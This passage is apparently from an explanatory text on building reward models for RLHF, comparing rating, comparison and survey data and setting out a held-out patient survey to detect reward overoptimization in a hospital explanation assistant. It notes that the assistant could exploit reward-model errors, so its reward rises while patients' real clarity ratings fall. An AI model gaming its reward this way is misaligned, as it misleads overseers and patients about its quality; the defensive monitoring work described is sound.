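| Training data | What the model learns to predict | What its output means |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | Which of two answers to a prompt annotators prefer | A score with no fixed zero or units |
| Ratings only | The rating annotators would give an answer | A point on the rating scale |
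| Ratings, then comparisons | First the rating, then which answer annotators prefer | A score that may no longer fit the rating scale |
| Survey answers, as in AlignSurvey | How a person with a given background answers a question | A survey answer, not a score for a text |

The first three kinds of reward model differed only slightly in accuracy on HelpSteer2-Preference. How Wang and colleagues used the comparisons affected accuracy at least as much as whether they used them. Their comparison-only model scored 91.5% when it learned only which answer was preferred, and 92.7% when a "much better" verdict counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one.

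The combined model began by predicting helpfulness from 0 to 4, but after training on comparisons and a final adjustment, its test scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, so they can't be read as ratings on that scale. A developer who needs to know how clear patients find a text should keep a copy of the ratings model. Wang and colleagues also dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had preferences that averaged roughly zero. This made the labels more consistent, but a survey would have shown that people were divided on those pairs.

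They then used the combined model to train Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. With the best method, its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. Training directly on the comparisons gave about 53. The best model's answers on another test grew 27% longer, though it did much better on a third test that adjusts for length. All three tests used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so they don't measure how satisfied people would have been. The main results use only one reward model for reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from them whether training that reward model on both kinds of data produced a better language model than ratings alone would have.

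In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on survey answers. They started with three small open models and trained them on about 44,000 interview dialogues and 411,000 records from American, European and Chinese surveys. They then trained the models further on specific tasks, such as predicting which option a person with a given background chose.

| | Their own questionnaire | Chinese income survey | US General Social Survey |
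|---|---|---|---|
| Answers predicted correctly, GPT-4o with three examples | 47.9% | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| Answers predicted correctly, trained Qwen 7B model | 55.5% | 67.2% | 51.5% |

The gain in matching groups' overall distributions of answers was larger still. On the researchers' own questionnaire, the distance between predicted and real distributions, where 0 is a perfect match, was 1.79 for GPT-4o, 2.0 for the model without task-specific training, and 0.05 with it. However, the training and test answers came from the same questionnaire, which had only about ten questions. Learning how people usually answer those questions is much easier than predicting answers to a new one, and the main results include no comparison with a simple statistical model.

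These models can't train the developer's assistant, because they predict people's answers from their backgrounds and don't score explanations. To train on survey answers, the developer would have to collect patients' clarity ratings of many explanations and fit a model that predicts the rating from the text, and perhaps from the patient's age. The result would be a ratings-based reward model with a better sample of people. It would give scores on the survey's scale, but the assistant could still exploit its errors.

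### Surveying patients during training

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises testing the finished model with human judgements not used in training. It is safer for the developer to start this testing before the model is finished.

1. Set aside some patients and questions before training starts. Answers from the reserved patients should never train the reward model, calibrate it or help to choose its prompt. At least one reserved question should cover something the reward doesn't measure, such as "What does your result mean?"
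2. Decide in advance when to survey, for example each time the KL divergence from the original assistant reaches a set value. The reward itself is a poor guide to timing, since it usually keeps rising.
3. At each stage, randomly assign reserved patients to read either the original explanation or the current one, and ask both groups the survey questions.
4. Stop when the patients' ratings no longer match what the calibrated reward predicts, and return to the last version that did well.
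5. Before training further, collect new judgements of the current assistant's texts and retrain the reward model on them.

Suppose 400 patients rate the current version at each stage, with these results.

| Stage | Rating predicted from the reward | Patients' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, each average has a margin of error of about 0.1. The gap of 0.5 at stage 3 is too large to be chance, though the gap at stage 2 could be, so the developer should go back to stage 2. The version with the highest of several noisy averages tends to look better than it is, so a new group of patients should rate it before the hospital reports a figure.

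Recalibrating the scores won't fix the training by itself. If higher scores still translate into higher ratings, the same draft will get the top rating every time. The curve in *Causal Judge Evaluation* can never fall as the score rises, so it couldn't show that the highest-scoring drafts have become the least clear. A curve that can fall would reveal the problem, and retraining the reward model on those drafts may correct it.

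Retraining in several rounds seems to help. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would raise the final gold score by β × d × ln k, assuming that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the idea with simulated human feedback and found that overoptimization decreased from round to round, although the gains also shrank. Starting each round from the original model was most reliable. Runs that continued from an overoptimized model often failed to recover, so the developer should keep a copy of the original assistant and of every version that patients have rated.
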